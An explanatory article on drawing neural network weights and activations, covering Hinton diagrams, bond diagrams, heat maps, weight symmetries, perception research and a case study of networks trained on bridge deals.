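# Looking at neural networks: drawing weights and activations so that people can spot patterns

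## What is there to see inside a trained network, and why look?

A neural network is a computer program that turns input numbers into output numbers through many small, similar calculations. The inputs might be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the outputs a score for each object the photograph could show. A programmer chooses the network's structure. A training procedure then sets the numbers inside it, changing them a little at a time so that the outputs on example data come closer to the right answers. The result is a large collection of unlabelled numbers. Neural network visualisation means drawing those numbers as grids, diagrams or scatter plots so that a person can look for structure in them.

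People draw weights and activations because a trained network can work well without anyone knowing how it works. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes that people outside the field are often surprised and alarmed to learn that developers don't understand their own AI systems.

### One neuron, worked through

A neural network is made up of small calculations called neurons. A neuron takes several input numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and adds another number, the bias. It then passes the total through an activation function. A common activation function is the rectifier, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total as it is and replaces a negative total with zero.

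Take a neuron with four inputs, weights of (2, −1, 0.5, 0) and a bias of −1. For the inputs (1, 0, 1, 0) the sum is:

(2 × 1) + (−1 × 0) + (0.5 × 1) + (0 × 0) − 1 = 1.5

The rectifier leaves 1.5 unchanged, so the neuron's activation is 1.5. The weights show how each input affects the total. The first input raises it strongly, which researchers describe as exciting the neuron. The second lowers it, or inhibits the neuron. The third raises it slightly, and the fourth has no effect. The bias acts as a threshold, because the activation is above zero only when the weighted inputs add up to more than 1. With the inputs (0, 1, 1, 0), the total is −1.5, so the activation is zero.

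Networks arrange neurons in layers, and in the simplest design every neuron in a layer receives the activations of all the neurons in the layer before. Neurons that are neither inputs nor outputs are called hidden neurons. The weight matrix between two layers has one row of weights for each receiving neuron. *Neuron Interpretation*, a set of class notes (Feucht and Bau, 2024), works through a three-by-three matrix with incoming activations of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The top row, with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, gives an activation of 0.67. The bottom row, with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, includes the two weights largest in magnitude, but its activation is zero because the weighted sum is negative. A drawing that showed large weights as large marks would therefore make the bottom neuron the most prominent, although it outputs zero for this input.

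Many image networks apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, an operation called convolution. A "neuron" in such a network produces a map of activations across the image. Feucht and Bau point out that some researchers call this map a channel and use "neuron" only for a single position within it.

### Weights, activations and attributions

Drawings of networks often look alike, since a coloured grid can hold any kind of number. It matters a good deal which kind it holds. The neuron above can serve again, this time with two different inputs:

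| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, the same for every example | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | |
| Example A, input values | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | | 1.5 |
| Example A, contributions | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | |
| Example B, input values | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | | 0.5 |
| Example B, contributions | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | |

Weights stay fixed once training ends, so a picture of a neuron's weights shows in general which inputs would raise its activation and which would lower it.

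Activations exist only when the network runs, and each input produces a new set that shows what the network computed for that input. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes an image network's activations at one layer as a cube of cells. Two dimensions of the cube correspond to position in the image and the third to the detectors, so each cell records how strongly one detector fired at one place.

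An attribution measures how much some part of a network contributed to one particular output. For a single neuron this is easy to calculate, because each input's contribution is its value times its weight. The second input has a weight of −1 in both examples, but it contributes zero in example A, where the input is absent, and −1 in example B. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, gives the familiar example of a heatmap laid over a photograph to mark the pixels that most strongly support the network's classification. In a deep network, the effect of an early part passes through many later neurons, some of which a rectifier has set to zero. An attribution method therefore needs a rule for dividing the credit, and methods with different rules can give different heatmaps for the same decision.

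Confusing these quantities leads to mistakes. A strong mark in a picture of weights means that an input would matter if it were present, while a strong mark in an attribution map means that, according to the attribution method, the input did matter in this case.

### What a plot shows that an average hides

A famous example shows why people draw these numbers as well as analysing them with statistics. In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe published four data sets of eleven points each to counter the notion, which Scientific American quotes from his paper, that "numerical calculations are exact, but graphs are rough". In all four sets the mean of x is 9, the mean of y is 7.50, the correlation is 0.816 and the best-fitting straight line is y = 3 + 0.5x. The share of the variation in y that the line explains is also nearly identical, at 0.6663 in one set and 0.6667 in another, according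 to lecture notes from Duke University.

The four plots look very different. The first shows a loose cloud of points around a rising line, and the second shows a smooth arch. In the third, ten points lie almost exactly on a line, while one point far above it pulls the fitted line away from the rest. The fourth has ten points stacked at x = 8 and a single point at x = 19, which alone determines the slope. These differences are obvious in the plots but can't be recovered from the summary figures.

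The same thing happens with weights. A neuron that looks at a three-by-three patch of pixels might have a weight of +1 on each pixel of the middle column and −1 on the other six. It responds best to a bright vertical line. Shuffling the nine weights among the pixels leaves their mean, spread and histogram unchanged, but the neuron no longer works as a line detector. Only a display that keeps each weight in its place lets a viewer tell the two neurons apart. Hohman and colleagues similarly note that the measures developers follow during training, such as accuracy, are key indicators of progress but reduce a network to a handful of numbers that leave out much of its detail.

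People notice some properties of a drawing quickly, with little deliberate search. A mark stands out if it is much larger than its neighbours or has a contrasting colour. Marks that lie close together look like a group, and it is easy to notice mirror symmetry or a point that breaks an otherwise regular arrangement. Reading exact values is much slower. A good drawing of weights therefore uses size and colour to show the quantities that matter most, usually magnitude and sign. Symmetry has also been useful. In *Zoom In*, an essay on the image-recognition network InceptionV1, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report that they had expected the connections between its neurons to be messy but found regular structures, many of them symmetrical.

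### When a picture of weights can be read

Plotting a weight matrix takes a line or two of code, but the result is often a speckled grid. Whether a person can read it depends on three conditions.

*At least one end of each connection has a known meaning.* Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, points out that the line of code y = x + 5 is meaningless to a reader who does not know what x and y are. He requires both ends to be known, since a weight describes how one activation affects another. But one known end is enough to start, because a reader can often work out the other from it. The worked neuron's weights (2, −1, 0.5, 0) suggest nothing on their own, but if its four inputs stood for "has wheels", "has fur", "has windows" and "it is raining", they would suggest a crude vehicle detector that is unaffected by the weather.

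Input and output layers have such labels, in the form of pixels and class names. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) gives this as the reason that pictures of first-layer weights are common in research on image networks, while pictures of the weights between hidden layers are rare. Olah's conference slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, show the difficulty as a fragment of code in which every variable, from "is_line" to "is_car", has question marks where its definition should be. Voss and colleagues supply the missing labels with feature visualisation, which computes an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. They put these images at the ends of the connections and describe them as automatic variable names.

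Some neurons cannot be described by a single name. Olah and colleagues found one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They note that if a neuron with five unrelated meanings connects to another with five, the weight between them represents 25 possible relations that a reader cannot separate.

*The layout puts related items together.* Pixels have a natural arrangement, so a vertical line in the weights looks like a vertical line on the page. Hidden neurons in an ordinary layer have no such order. Swapping two of them, together with all their connections, changes how the weight matrix looks but not the network's outputs. The person making the drawing has to choose the order, and that choice determines which patterns a viewer can see. Hohman and colleagues describe an example using the confusion matrix, which counts how often a classifier mistakes each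 class for each other class. A tool named Blocks lets users sort the rows and columns, which leaves the counts unchanged but reveals that errors often follow a hierarchy of classes.

*A readable drawing has few enough marks to take in.* The number of connections in a network grows much faster than the number of neurons. A small network for reading handwritten digits might have 784 inputs (one for each pixel of a 28 by 28 image), 30 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, which gives it 23,820 weights. The largest language models have hundreds of billions. Drawn as lines between points, even a moderate number of connections can turn into what Hohman and colleagues call a "hairball", in which the crossings hide any pattern. The usual remedy is to draw only the largest weights. Voss and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out a long tail of small weights, and that they do not know how much of the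 network's behaviour depends on them.

### The case for looking, and an objection

Researchers who want to reverse engineer networks give the fullest reason for reading weights despite these demands. Voss and colleagues compare the task to working out what a compiled program does. A compiler translates code with meaningful names and comments into machine instructions that keep neither, but someone who has only the compiled version can still work out how it functions by patient study. The weights correspond to the compiled instructions, and Olah extends the comparison by likening activations to the contents of the computer's memory while the program runs.

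Olah also argues for studying the weights rather than behaviour alone because there are far too many possible inputs to test. Even if every pixel in a 28 by 28 image could only be black or white, there would be about 10^236 possible images. The weights are a finite description of what the network does with all of these images, and the digit reader above needs fewer than 24,000 weights.

Neuroscientists put great effort into mapping which neurons in a brain connect to which, and Voss and colleagues observe that such a map would only show which weights are not zero. It would not show whether a connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly. Researchers who study artificial networks already have all of this information, and Voss and colleagues find it surprising how seldom they look at it. Olah and colleagues compare the possible gain from looking to what microscopes did for biology. They describe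 seeing how a car detector in InceptionV1 is built from detectors for wheels and windows, and they claim that one can "literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights".

These claims rest mainly on close study of a single image network, as the essay admits. The comparison with software also has a weak point, because a person wrote the original program in parts that made sense to people, and training need not produce such parts. Olah concedes that many neurons lack a tidy meaning and that this makes the work much harder. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) goes further and argues that the evidence does not justify a general belief that units and their weights stand for individual aspects of the world. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* raises the broader objection that complex systems do not reduce easily to simple mechanisms,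 and that scientists who study them tend to move to higher-level descriptions as the systems grow.

Another objection, which applies even to small networks, is that a pattern people can see may not be one the network uses. Suppose the corner pixels are blank, with a value of zero, in every image given to a network that reads digits. Standard training changes each weight in proportion to the input on its connection, so the weights on those pixels keep their random starting values unless training also shrinks all weights. A chance cluster of large weights in a corner would stand out in a drawing but have no effect on any output.

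Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that relying on intuition of this kind risks "illusory progress" and has in some cases already caused it. The same doubt applies to the images used to label hidden neurons. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose feature visualisations show arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the networks process natural images. They also found that unaltered networks process feature visualisations very differently from natural images. This finding weakens the support for a label based only on such an image, but does not show that the label is wrong.

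Leavitt and Morcos recommend treating intuition as a source of hypotheses that a test could prove false. A quick test for the cluster in the corner is to set its weights to zero and run the digits through the network again. When we do this, every output stays the same.

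## How are connection weights drawn?

What a person notices in a set of weights depends on how someone has drawn them. The four main drawings are the Hinton diagram, the bond diagram, the node-link diagram and the heat map. A network with six weights is enough to compare them. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

- h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
- h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
- y = h1 − 2·h2

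The network computes exclusive-or, a function that equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1:

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When both inputs are 1, h1 reaches 2, but h2 is also above zero, and its weight of −2 brings the output back to zero. Both hidden neurons have incoming weights of 1 and 1. They differ only in their biases, which are 0 for h1 and −1 for h2, so a drawing without biases cannot show how this network works.

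### Four drawings of one network

A Hinton diagram, named after the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, is a grid with one square for each weight. A square's position shows which two neurons the weight connects. Its area shows the weight's magnitude and its colour shows the sign, usually white for positive and black for negative. In the exclusive-or network, the weights into the hidden layer make a two-by-two grid of equal white squares. The weights into the output make a row of two, with a white square for h1 and a black square of twice the area for h2. The rows for h1 and h2 in the two-by-two grid look identical because the biases are missing. An extra column for biases distinguishes them, with an empty cell for h1 and a black square for h2.

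The format is compact, and *Preliminary Research*, a student project report from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, notes that it makes the purpose of a single neuron easy to pick out. But the route from input to output is harder to see. To follow x1 through h2 to y, the reader has to find a square in one grid, remember which neuron it belongs to and look for that neuron again in the other grid.

In 1989, Wejchert and Tesauro introduced the bond diagram in *Neural Network Visualization* to keep these routes visible. Each neuron is a circle at its place in the network, with an area proportional to its threshold, which is the bias with the sign reversed. For each connection, a triangle starts at the sending neuron and points towards the receiving one. The triangle's length shows the weight's magnitude, and its colour shows the sign, red for positive and blue for negative. In the exclusive-or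 network, four red triangles of equal length run from the inputs to the hidden neurons. A fifth red triangle runs from h1 to y, and a blue one twice as long runs from h2 to y. The area of h2's circle represents its threshold of 1, while h1 has no visible circle because its threshold is 0.

The bond diagram shows the difference between h1 and h2, but the reader has to compare unlike shapes. The threshold of h2 equals each of its incoming weights, and readers can't tell this from a disc and two triangles. WPI makes this criticism and adds that long triangles take up a lot of space.

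A node-link diagram replaces the triangles with plain lines. Neurons usually stand in columns, one for each layer. The thickness of a line shows the magnitude of the weight, and its colour shows the sign. For exclusive-or, the line from h2 to y is twice as thick as the other five and has a different colour. *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (Smilkov, Carter and colleagues, 2017) describes a well-known example, TensorFlow Playground, a teaching tool that runs in a web browser. The tool also places a small picture inside each neuron, showing the neuron's response to every combination of two inputs between −1 and 1. In such a picture, h1 would be active over half of the square and h2 only in one corner, which makes the effect of the bias visible. Thickness can show only a limited range of weights, however, because thick lines soon cover one another.

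A heat map also uses a grid, but gives every weight a cell of the same size and shows its value by colour alone. The Stuttgart Neural Network Simulator offered both kinds of grid in the 1990s. According to its manual page, *Weight Display*, it drew Hinton diagrams on black-and-white screens and heat maps on colour screens, with white for zero, bright green for large positive weights and bright red for large negative ones. The exclusive-or network would appear as five pale green cells and one bright red cell. A viewer can see that the red weight is the strongest, but would struggle to tell that it is twice as strong as the others. But a cell can shrink to a single pixel, so a matrix with tens of thousands of weights can fit on one screen.

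### Watching small networks learn

Wejchert and Tesauro animated their diagrams while networks learned Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. The easiest was the majority function, which equals 1 when more than half of the inputs are 1. The weights started small and random, then grew to be positive and almost uniform, drawn as triangles next to a large disc for the output's threshold. The function requires this pattern because every input counts equally and the threshold sets how many inputs must be 1.

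In a harder task, the network had two hidden neurons and had to recognise symmetric patterns, such as 1 0 1 1 0 1, among all possible patterns of six inputs. After training, the outermost pair of inputs had the strongest weights, and the other pairs had successively weaker ones. Which pair became strongest depended on the random starting weights.

A hierarchy of weights lets the network separate symmetric inputs from asymmetric ones. Suppose the weights into a hidden neuron are 4, 2, 1, −1, −2 and −4. Every symmetric input gives a sum of zero, because each weight cancels its mirror image. Every asymmetric input gives a nonzero sum, because 4, 2 and 1 cannot cancel one another, whatever their signs. If the weights were 1, 1, 1, −1, −1 and −1, the asymmetric input 1 0 0 0 1 0 would also give zero, and the network would misclassify it as symmetric.

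The animations also showed that the signs of the weights into the hidden neurons settled early, and that later training adjusted their relative sizes. Wejchert and Tesauro followed this more closely with what they call a trajectory diagram. Each of the six weights into a hidden neuron is drawn as an arrow along its own spoke in the plane, and the arrows add up to a single point, which moves as the network learns. Different weights can produce the same point. If the spokes are evenly spaced, for example, raising the weights on two opposite spokes by the same amount doesn't move the point.

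In the successful runs, the points for the two hidden neurons either followed matching paths or moved in opposite directions. Two neurons with matching weights can both be useful if their thresholds differ, as with h1 and h2. In most of the failed runs, one neuron followed a normal path while the other took a completely different one early in training. Wejchert and Tesauro attribute this to wrong signs on the second neuron's weights, which training could not correct. Based on these plots, they suggest setting the initial directions correctly, but they don't report testing this or say how many runs they observed. The networks were also tiny. The symmetry network had 14 weights, and on an ordinary workstation of the time the animation ran at a usable speed only for networks with up to about 30 weights.

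### One function, many pictures

Swapping hidden neurons is one of three ways to change a drawing of a network without changing what the network computes. The output of a network with one hidden layer is a sum of one term for each hidden neuron:

y = v₁·f(w₁·x + b₁) + v₂·f(w₂·x + b₂) + …

Here w stands for a neuron's incoming weights, b for its bias, v for its outgoing weight and f for the activation function.

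Swapping neurons only reorders the terms of this sum. A layer of 25 hidden neurons has 25 × 24 × … × 1 possible orders, or about 1.6 × 10^25.

Some networks use the activation function tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, for which tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). This means that v·tanh(w·x + b) = (−v)·tanh(−w·x − b). Reversing the signs of a tanh neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights swaps its colours in a drawing but leaves the output unchanged. With 25 such neurons, each ordering of the neurons has 2^25, or about 34 million, equivalent versions.

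Rectifier neurons allow a change of scale instead. For any positive number c, max(0, c·z) = c·max(0, z), so v·max(0, w·x + b) = (v/c)·max(0, c·w·x + c·b). In the exclusive-or network, h2 could have incoming weights of 10 and 10, a bias of −10 and an outgoing weight of −0.2 without changing any of the network's outputs. A Hinton diagram of this version would have two large squares leading into h2 and a barely visible one leading out, so a reader might think h2 hardly matters.

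One can easily remove part of this freedom before drawing. For a rectifier neuron, one can divide the incoming weights and the bias by the length of the incoming weight vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) and multiply the outgoing weight by the same number. Both versions of h2 then have incoming weights of 0.71 and 0.71, a bias of −0.71 and an outgoing weight of −2.83. For a tanh neuron, one can choose the signs so that the outgoing weight is positive. These steps don't fix the order of the neurons.

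In *Model-invariant weight distribution descriptors for visual exploration of neural networks en masse*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2024) compared 13,000 image networks. Because of the symmetries, they could not compare weights one by one. They divided each network's list of weights into 32 stretches, from the early layers to the late ones, and drew a histogram for each stretch, since a histogram does not depend on the order of the weights within it. The histograms revealed a good deal about the training settings but could not reliably show whether a network worked. Two networks trained on the same handwritten digits had similar histograms, although one was 99.0% accurate and the other only 19.6%.

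Another way to fix the order is to give the hidden neurons names from the start. *Visualizing Learning and Computation in Artificial Neural Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1992) surveys the drawing techniques of its time and applies some of them to knowledge-based networks, whose connections and starting weights are determined by a set of approximately correct rules. Craven and Shavlik consider these networks easier to interpret than ordinary ones because a viewer can relate the drawing to the rules.

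### Sorting the rows and columns

When nothing else fixes the order of the hidden neurons, it helps to put similar ones together. Take four hidden neurons, A to D, with four inputs:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The weights form a chequerboard. Moving C next to A, and x3 next to x1, turns it into two blocks:

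| | x1 | x3 | x2 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

No weight has changed, but the layer's two separate groups are now easy to see. For a larger matrix, a program can measure how similar each pair of rows is, for example by their correlation, place similar rows side by side, and then do the same for the columns. Each row and column has to move as a whole. The columns of the next weight matrix must be put in the same order as the rows of this one, because both correspond to the same hidden neurons.

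A network that imitates a simulation of yeast cells shows why it matters to keep rows and columns whole. When yeast cells mate, a protein called Cdc42 gathers on one side of the cell membrane. The simulation has 35 input parameters and takes hours to run. In *NNVA*, Hazarika, Li and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict its results. The network has one input for each parameter, hidden layers of 1,024, 800 and 500 neurons, and 400 outputs, each giving the protein concentration at one point around the membrane.

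Hazarika and colleagues drew the weights between the inputs and the 1,024 hidden neurons as a heat map with one row for each parameter, and sorted each row from lowest to highest. Because they sorted the rows separately, a column no longer stood for one neuron, so the heat map could not have shown any blocks, but it did show how widely each parameter's weights were spread. Seven parameters had relatively large weights, both positive and negative. The researchers took this as a sign that the ranges of these parameters had been too narrow, which agreed with an earlier analysis of the simulation. A simpler reading would be that the result depends more on these seven, since all 35 inputs had the same range of −1 to 1.

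The final weight matrix needed no sorting because its 400 columns follow the order of the points around the membrane. The middle columns correspond to the top of the cell, where the protein should gather. Hazarika and colleagues picked out 95 of the 500 neurons in the last hidden layer that had large positive weights in those columns, and calculated which parameters affected them most. The top 15 parameters matched a ranking from the earlier analysis, except that three were one place off. This is encouraging, but the paper gives no ranking for the other 405 neurons, so it is unclear how much choosing neurons by the visible pattern contributed to the match.

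Hazarika and colleagues found no distinct patterns in the two matrices between hidden layers. These matrices contain 84% of the network's weights, all of which connect unlabelled neurons. The biologists who tried the program liked it overall, but felt that reading the weight matrices required a good understanding of the network's architecture.

### Scale, clipping and judgements of size

Every drawing also needs a scale that converts weights into sizes or colours. The Stuttgart simulator automatically computed the maximum size of its squares to make the best use of the display. With such a scale, one extreme weight can make the others hard to see. If one weight is 100 and the rest are close to 1, the other squares have about a hundredth of the largest square's area and may disappear.

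A common remedy is clipping, or drawing every weight beyond a chosen limit as if it were at the limit. Eilertsen and colleagues similarly restricted their histograms to weights between −5 and 5, which on average covered the range from about the 5th to the 95th percentile. Clipping makes differences among ordinary weights easier to see but hides differences among the largest ones, which can be essential. If someone clips the exclusive-or network at 1, the weight of −2 looks like −1. A viewer who took the drawing literally would read the output as y = h1 − h2, which is an ordinary "or" because it equals 1 when both inputs are 1.

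Scaling each matrix separately causes a similar problem, because the weights of 1 in the first layer then look as strong as the −2 in the second. In a heat map, the neutral colour also has to stand for zero. If the scale runs from −2 to 1 with white in the middle, white means −0.5, and a connection with no effect appears in the colour for positive weights.

Even with a sensible scale, people misjudge the sizes of squares. Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, explain this with a law from psychology, p = k·a^α, where a is actual size and p is perceived size. For lengths, the exponent α is close to 1, so a line that is twice as long looks about twice as long. For areas the exponent is smaller, and lecture slides from the University of Auckland use 0.7. With this value, a square with twice the area looks only 1.6 times as large, and one with ten times the area about five times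 as large. Viewers of a Hinton diagram will therefore tend to underestimate how far the largest weights exceed the rest. Cleveland and McGill don't consider enlarging the big squares a good solution, partly because the exponent differs from person to person.

Cleveland and McGill ranked ten ways of showing a quantity by how accurately they expected people to read them. Position along a common scale came first, length was in the third group, area was in the fourth, and shading and colour saturation came last. Their two experiments tested only part of this ranking. In one, 51 people estimated one part of a bar chart as a percentage of another, and their average errors were 1.4 to 2.5 times as large for lengths as for positions. The other compared angles with positions. A later study, *An experiment in graphical perception*, included areas and found that judgements of area were the least accurate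 of the six kinds it tested, while judgements of length were second to those of position.

By this ranking, a bond diagram should give more accurate readings than a Hinton diagram, and a heat map should give the least accurate. The ranking is only a rough guide, though. McColeman, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Ranks of Visual Channels*, asked people to reproduce charts of two, four or eight marks after a brief look. They found that the order of the encodings changed with the number of marks, and a weight matrix may have thousands. Davis, Pu and colleagues repeated Cleveland and McGill's experiment and found that the ranking also varies between individuals.

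Graphs also need to show patterns. Cleveland and McGill agree that a table would be better than any graph if readers only needed exact numbers. They assume that encodings people read more accurately also make patterns easier to recognise, but their experiments with bar and pie charts did not test this on large grids. For a matrix of 35 by 1,024, a heat map is still a reasonable choice because it can show all the weights at once. A Hinton diagram is more useful when the matrix is small and the viewer wants to know roughly how much larger one weight is than another.

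### Lines or grids

Researchers have also tested whether people read networks better as lines between points (node-link diagrams) or as grids (matrices). In *A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations*, Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola (2004) gave participants seven tasks with both kinds of drawing, using random graphs of three sizes and three densities. The tasks, listed in slides by Fekete (2014), included finding the point with the most connections, a connection between two given points, a common neighbour and a path. Node-link diagrams were preferable for small, sparse graphs of 20 points. For larger graphs, matrices gave better results on most tasks, but node-link diagrams did better throughout on path finding.

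The result of such a comparison depends on how well the researchers have arranged each drawing. Sansen, Bourqui and colleagues point out in *Edge Visual Encodings in Matrix-Based Diagrams* (2015) that the layout of a node-link diagram and the order of the rows in a matrix can both influence it. Practice also affects the result, since many people have never read a matrix of connections.

*Comparative Evaluation of Bipartite, Node-Link, and Matrix-Based Network Representations* (Abdelaal, Schiele and colleagues, 2022) included a layout closer to a layer of a neural network, with two lines of points and connections running between them. In an online experiment with 150 people, which included overview tasks on networks of 500 points, this layout was helpful for seeing the overall structure, but matrices were the most reliable across the different tasks.

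These results indirectly support drawing a large layer as a grid. In the graphs that Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola used, a connection was either present or absent. A fully connected layer has every possible connection, and the viewer wants to know which ones are strong and what sign they have. The layer's high density favours a grid. However, tracing an influence from an input to an output resembles path finding, which favours lines.

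The program that Nie, Healey and colleagues describe in *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Text Analytics* therefore draws the whole network with points and lines, and lets users see the weights between any two neighbouring layers as a matrix. For small networks it also offers a quilt, which joins the matrices of successive layers in a zigzag. In a quilt of the exclusive-or network, the two weights into the output would be beside the two-by-two grid, in the rows for h1 and h2. A reader could go down the column for x1 to the row for h2, then along that row to y, without searching for h2 in a separate grid.

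## What did the weights of networks trained on bridge deals show?

The card game bridge suits this kind of study well because a network can have one input neuron for each card, so one end of every first-layer connection has a known meaning. The cards also have a natural order by suit and rank, and bridge players give them point values that a reader can compare with the weights. Mossakowski and Mańdziuk (2004), in *Artificial Neural Networks for Solving Double Dummy Bridge Problems*, trained small networks to predict the results of bridge deals. In later papers they drew the weights as circles and looked for patterns that a bridge player would recognise.

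### The task and the codings

In bridge, a deal gives 13 of the 52 cards to each of four players, who form two partnerships, North–South and West–East. In each of 13 rounds, called tricks, every player puts down one card. The highest card of the suit led wins unless someone plays a trump, a card from the one suit that beats all the others. In a no-trump contract, there is no such suit. The double dummy problem is to work out how many tricks North–South will take if everyone can see all four hands and plays perfectly.

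Search programs can solve this problem exactly. Mossakowski and Mańdziuk took their examples from a library of 717,102 deals that GIB, a bridge program by Matt Ginsberg, had solved. For most networks they used 100,000 deals for training and a different 100,000 for testing. The networks received the positions of the cards and the number of tricks, but none of the rules, not even that there are four suits or that an ace beats a king.

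Mossakowski and Mańdziuk (2009), in *Learning without human expertise*, compared four ways of turning a deal into input numbers. The table gives the share of test deals on which one network of each type predicted exactly the right number of tricks:

| Input neurons | What one input stands for | No-trump | Spades as trumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 (26 per player) | The rank or the suit of some card in a hand | 31.04% | 36.82% |
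| 52 | Who holds a particular card | 34.66% | 40.13% |
| 104 (2 per card) | Which pair, or which partner, holds a particular card | 33.74% | 39.21% |
| 208 (52 per player) | Whether a particular player holds a particular card | 37.80% | 50.03% |

In the coding with 26 inputs per player, an input neuron does not belong to a fixed card, so a bridge player could not match its weights to a particular card. The other three codings tie each input to one card, and Mossakowski and Mańdziuk report similar weight patterns for all three. The coding with 208 inputs gives the best predictions. They designed it to make suit length easier to detect, since the number of cards a player holds in a suit is the number of ones among 13 inputs. However, they mostly interpret the weights of the networks with 52 inputs, which predicted less well.

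The 52-input networks first used 1.0 for a card held by North, 0.8 for South, −1.0 for West and −0.8 for East. A later version used 1 for a card held by North or South and −1 for one held by East or West. The most studied network has 25 hidden neurons and one output, with 52 × 25 connections into the hidden layer and 25 out of it, for a total of 1,325. Its output runs from 0.1 to 0.9, and each extra trick corresponds to a step of about 0.06.

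### Card values in a network without hidden neurons

The simplest network has no hidden neurons, so its 52 weights connect the cards directly to the estimate. *Weight Patterns in the Networks Trained to Solve Double Dummy Bridge Problem* (Mossakowski and Mańdziuk, 2005) lists these weights for no-trump contracts. In spades, the ace has a weight of 3.975, the king 2.643, the queen 1.676, the jack 1.047 and the two 0.342. Each rank's weight in the other suits is within 0.05 of its weight in spades. The network had no information that the suits should count alike, so the close match suggests that chance had little effect on these numbers.

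Many bridge players count four points for an ace, three for a king, two for a queen and one for a jack. Mossakowski and Mańdziuk describe the weights as very similar to this count, but the resemblance is weaker than it looks, because the ace's value of almost 4 comes from scaling. They report in two later papers, *Neural Networks and the Estimation of Hands' Strength in Contract Bridge* (2006) and the 2009 paper, that they had linearly scaled the weights to the range from 0 to 4.

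The position of zero is also arbitrary, which the papers don't mention. If a player gave every card one extra point, an ace would count 5, a king 4, a queen 3, a jack 2 and every other card 1. A partnership always holds 26 cards, so its total would rise by 26 on every deal and the ranking of deals would stay the same.

Only the differences between a neuron's 52 weights affect the network's estimate. Each player holds 13 cards, so the 52 inputs always add up to 13 × (1.0 + 0.8 − 1.0 − 0.8) = 0, and adding a number c to every weight doesn't change the neuron's total. If West and East both have the value −1.0, the inputs add up to −2.6 instead. Adding c to every weight then changes the total by −2.6c on every deal, which a change in the bias can cancel.

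Bridge players give a two no points, so a fair comparison has to set the network's value for a two to zero as well. The second row of the next table subtracts the weight of the two from every spade weight, then rescales the results so that the ace is worth 4. This calculation does not come from the papers.

| | Ace | King | Queen | Jack | Ten | Nine | Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights as printed | 3.975 | 2.643 | 1.676 | 1.047 | 0.660 | 0.496 | 0.342 |
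| Weights with the two at 0 and the ace at 4 | 4 | 2.53 | 1.47 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Standard count | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four Aces count, ace scaled to 4 | 4 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Andrews's values, ace scaled to 4 | 4 | 2.57 | 1.50 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0 |

With zero in the right place, the weights are closer to the Four Aces count, which gives 3, 2, 1 and 0.5 points, than to the standard count. The king's value, for example, differs by 0.13 from the Four Aces count and by 0.47 from the standard one.

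The weights can be checked against the last row, which gives the card values from Thomas Andrews's *Double Dummy Bridge evaluations*. Andrews derived them directly from the trick counts in Ginsberg's library. From the ace to the nine, his values differ from the shifted weights by less than 0.05, so the network had evidently learned a real regularity in the library. The close match is visible only after the weights are shifted.

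Four Aces is not the better count for every purpose. In *Card Values for Three Notrump*, Andrews studied whether a pair should undertake to win nine tricks at no-trump. For that decision, a count with the same proportions as Four Aces, plus a small value for the ten, made larger errors than the standard count. The best values he tried were 4, 2.8, 1.8, 1 and 0.4, which are closer to the standard ones.

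The network's accuracy doesn't show which count it resembles either. It gave the exact number of tricks on 31.29% of test deals, but a network that Mossakowski and Mańdziuk trained later, whose only input was North–South's total on the standard count, was right on 31.37%. They had earlier compared their networks with a simple rule that multiplies this total by 13/40. The rule was right on only 22.52% of deals, and they took the gap as a sign that the networks had gone well beyond counting points. Most of the gap must come from the rule's fixed multiplier, because the later network used the same standard card values but could adjust how points turn into tricks.

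### Patterns among the hidden neurons

A simple sum of card values gave the exact answer 31.29% of the time and came within one trick 76.15% of the time. Adding 25 hidden neurons, with all the patterns in their weights, raised these shares only to 34.02% and 79.95%.

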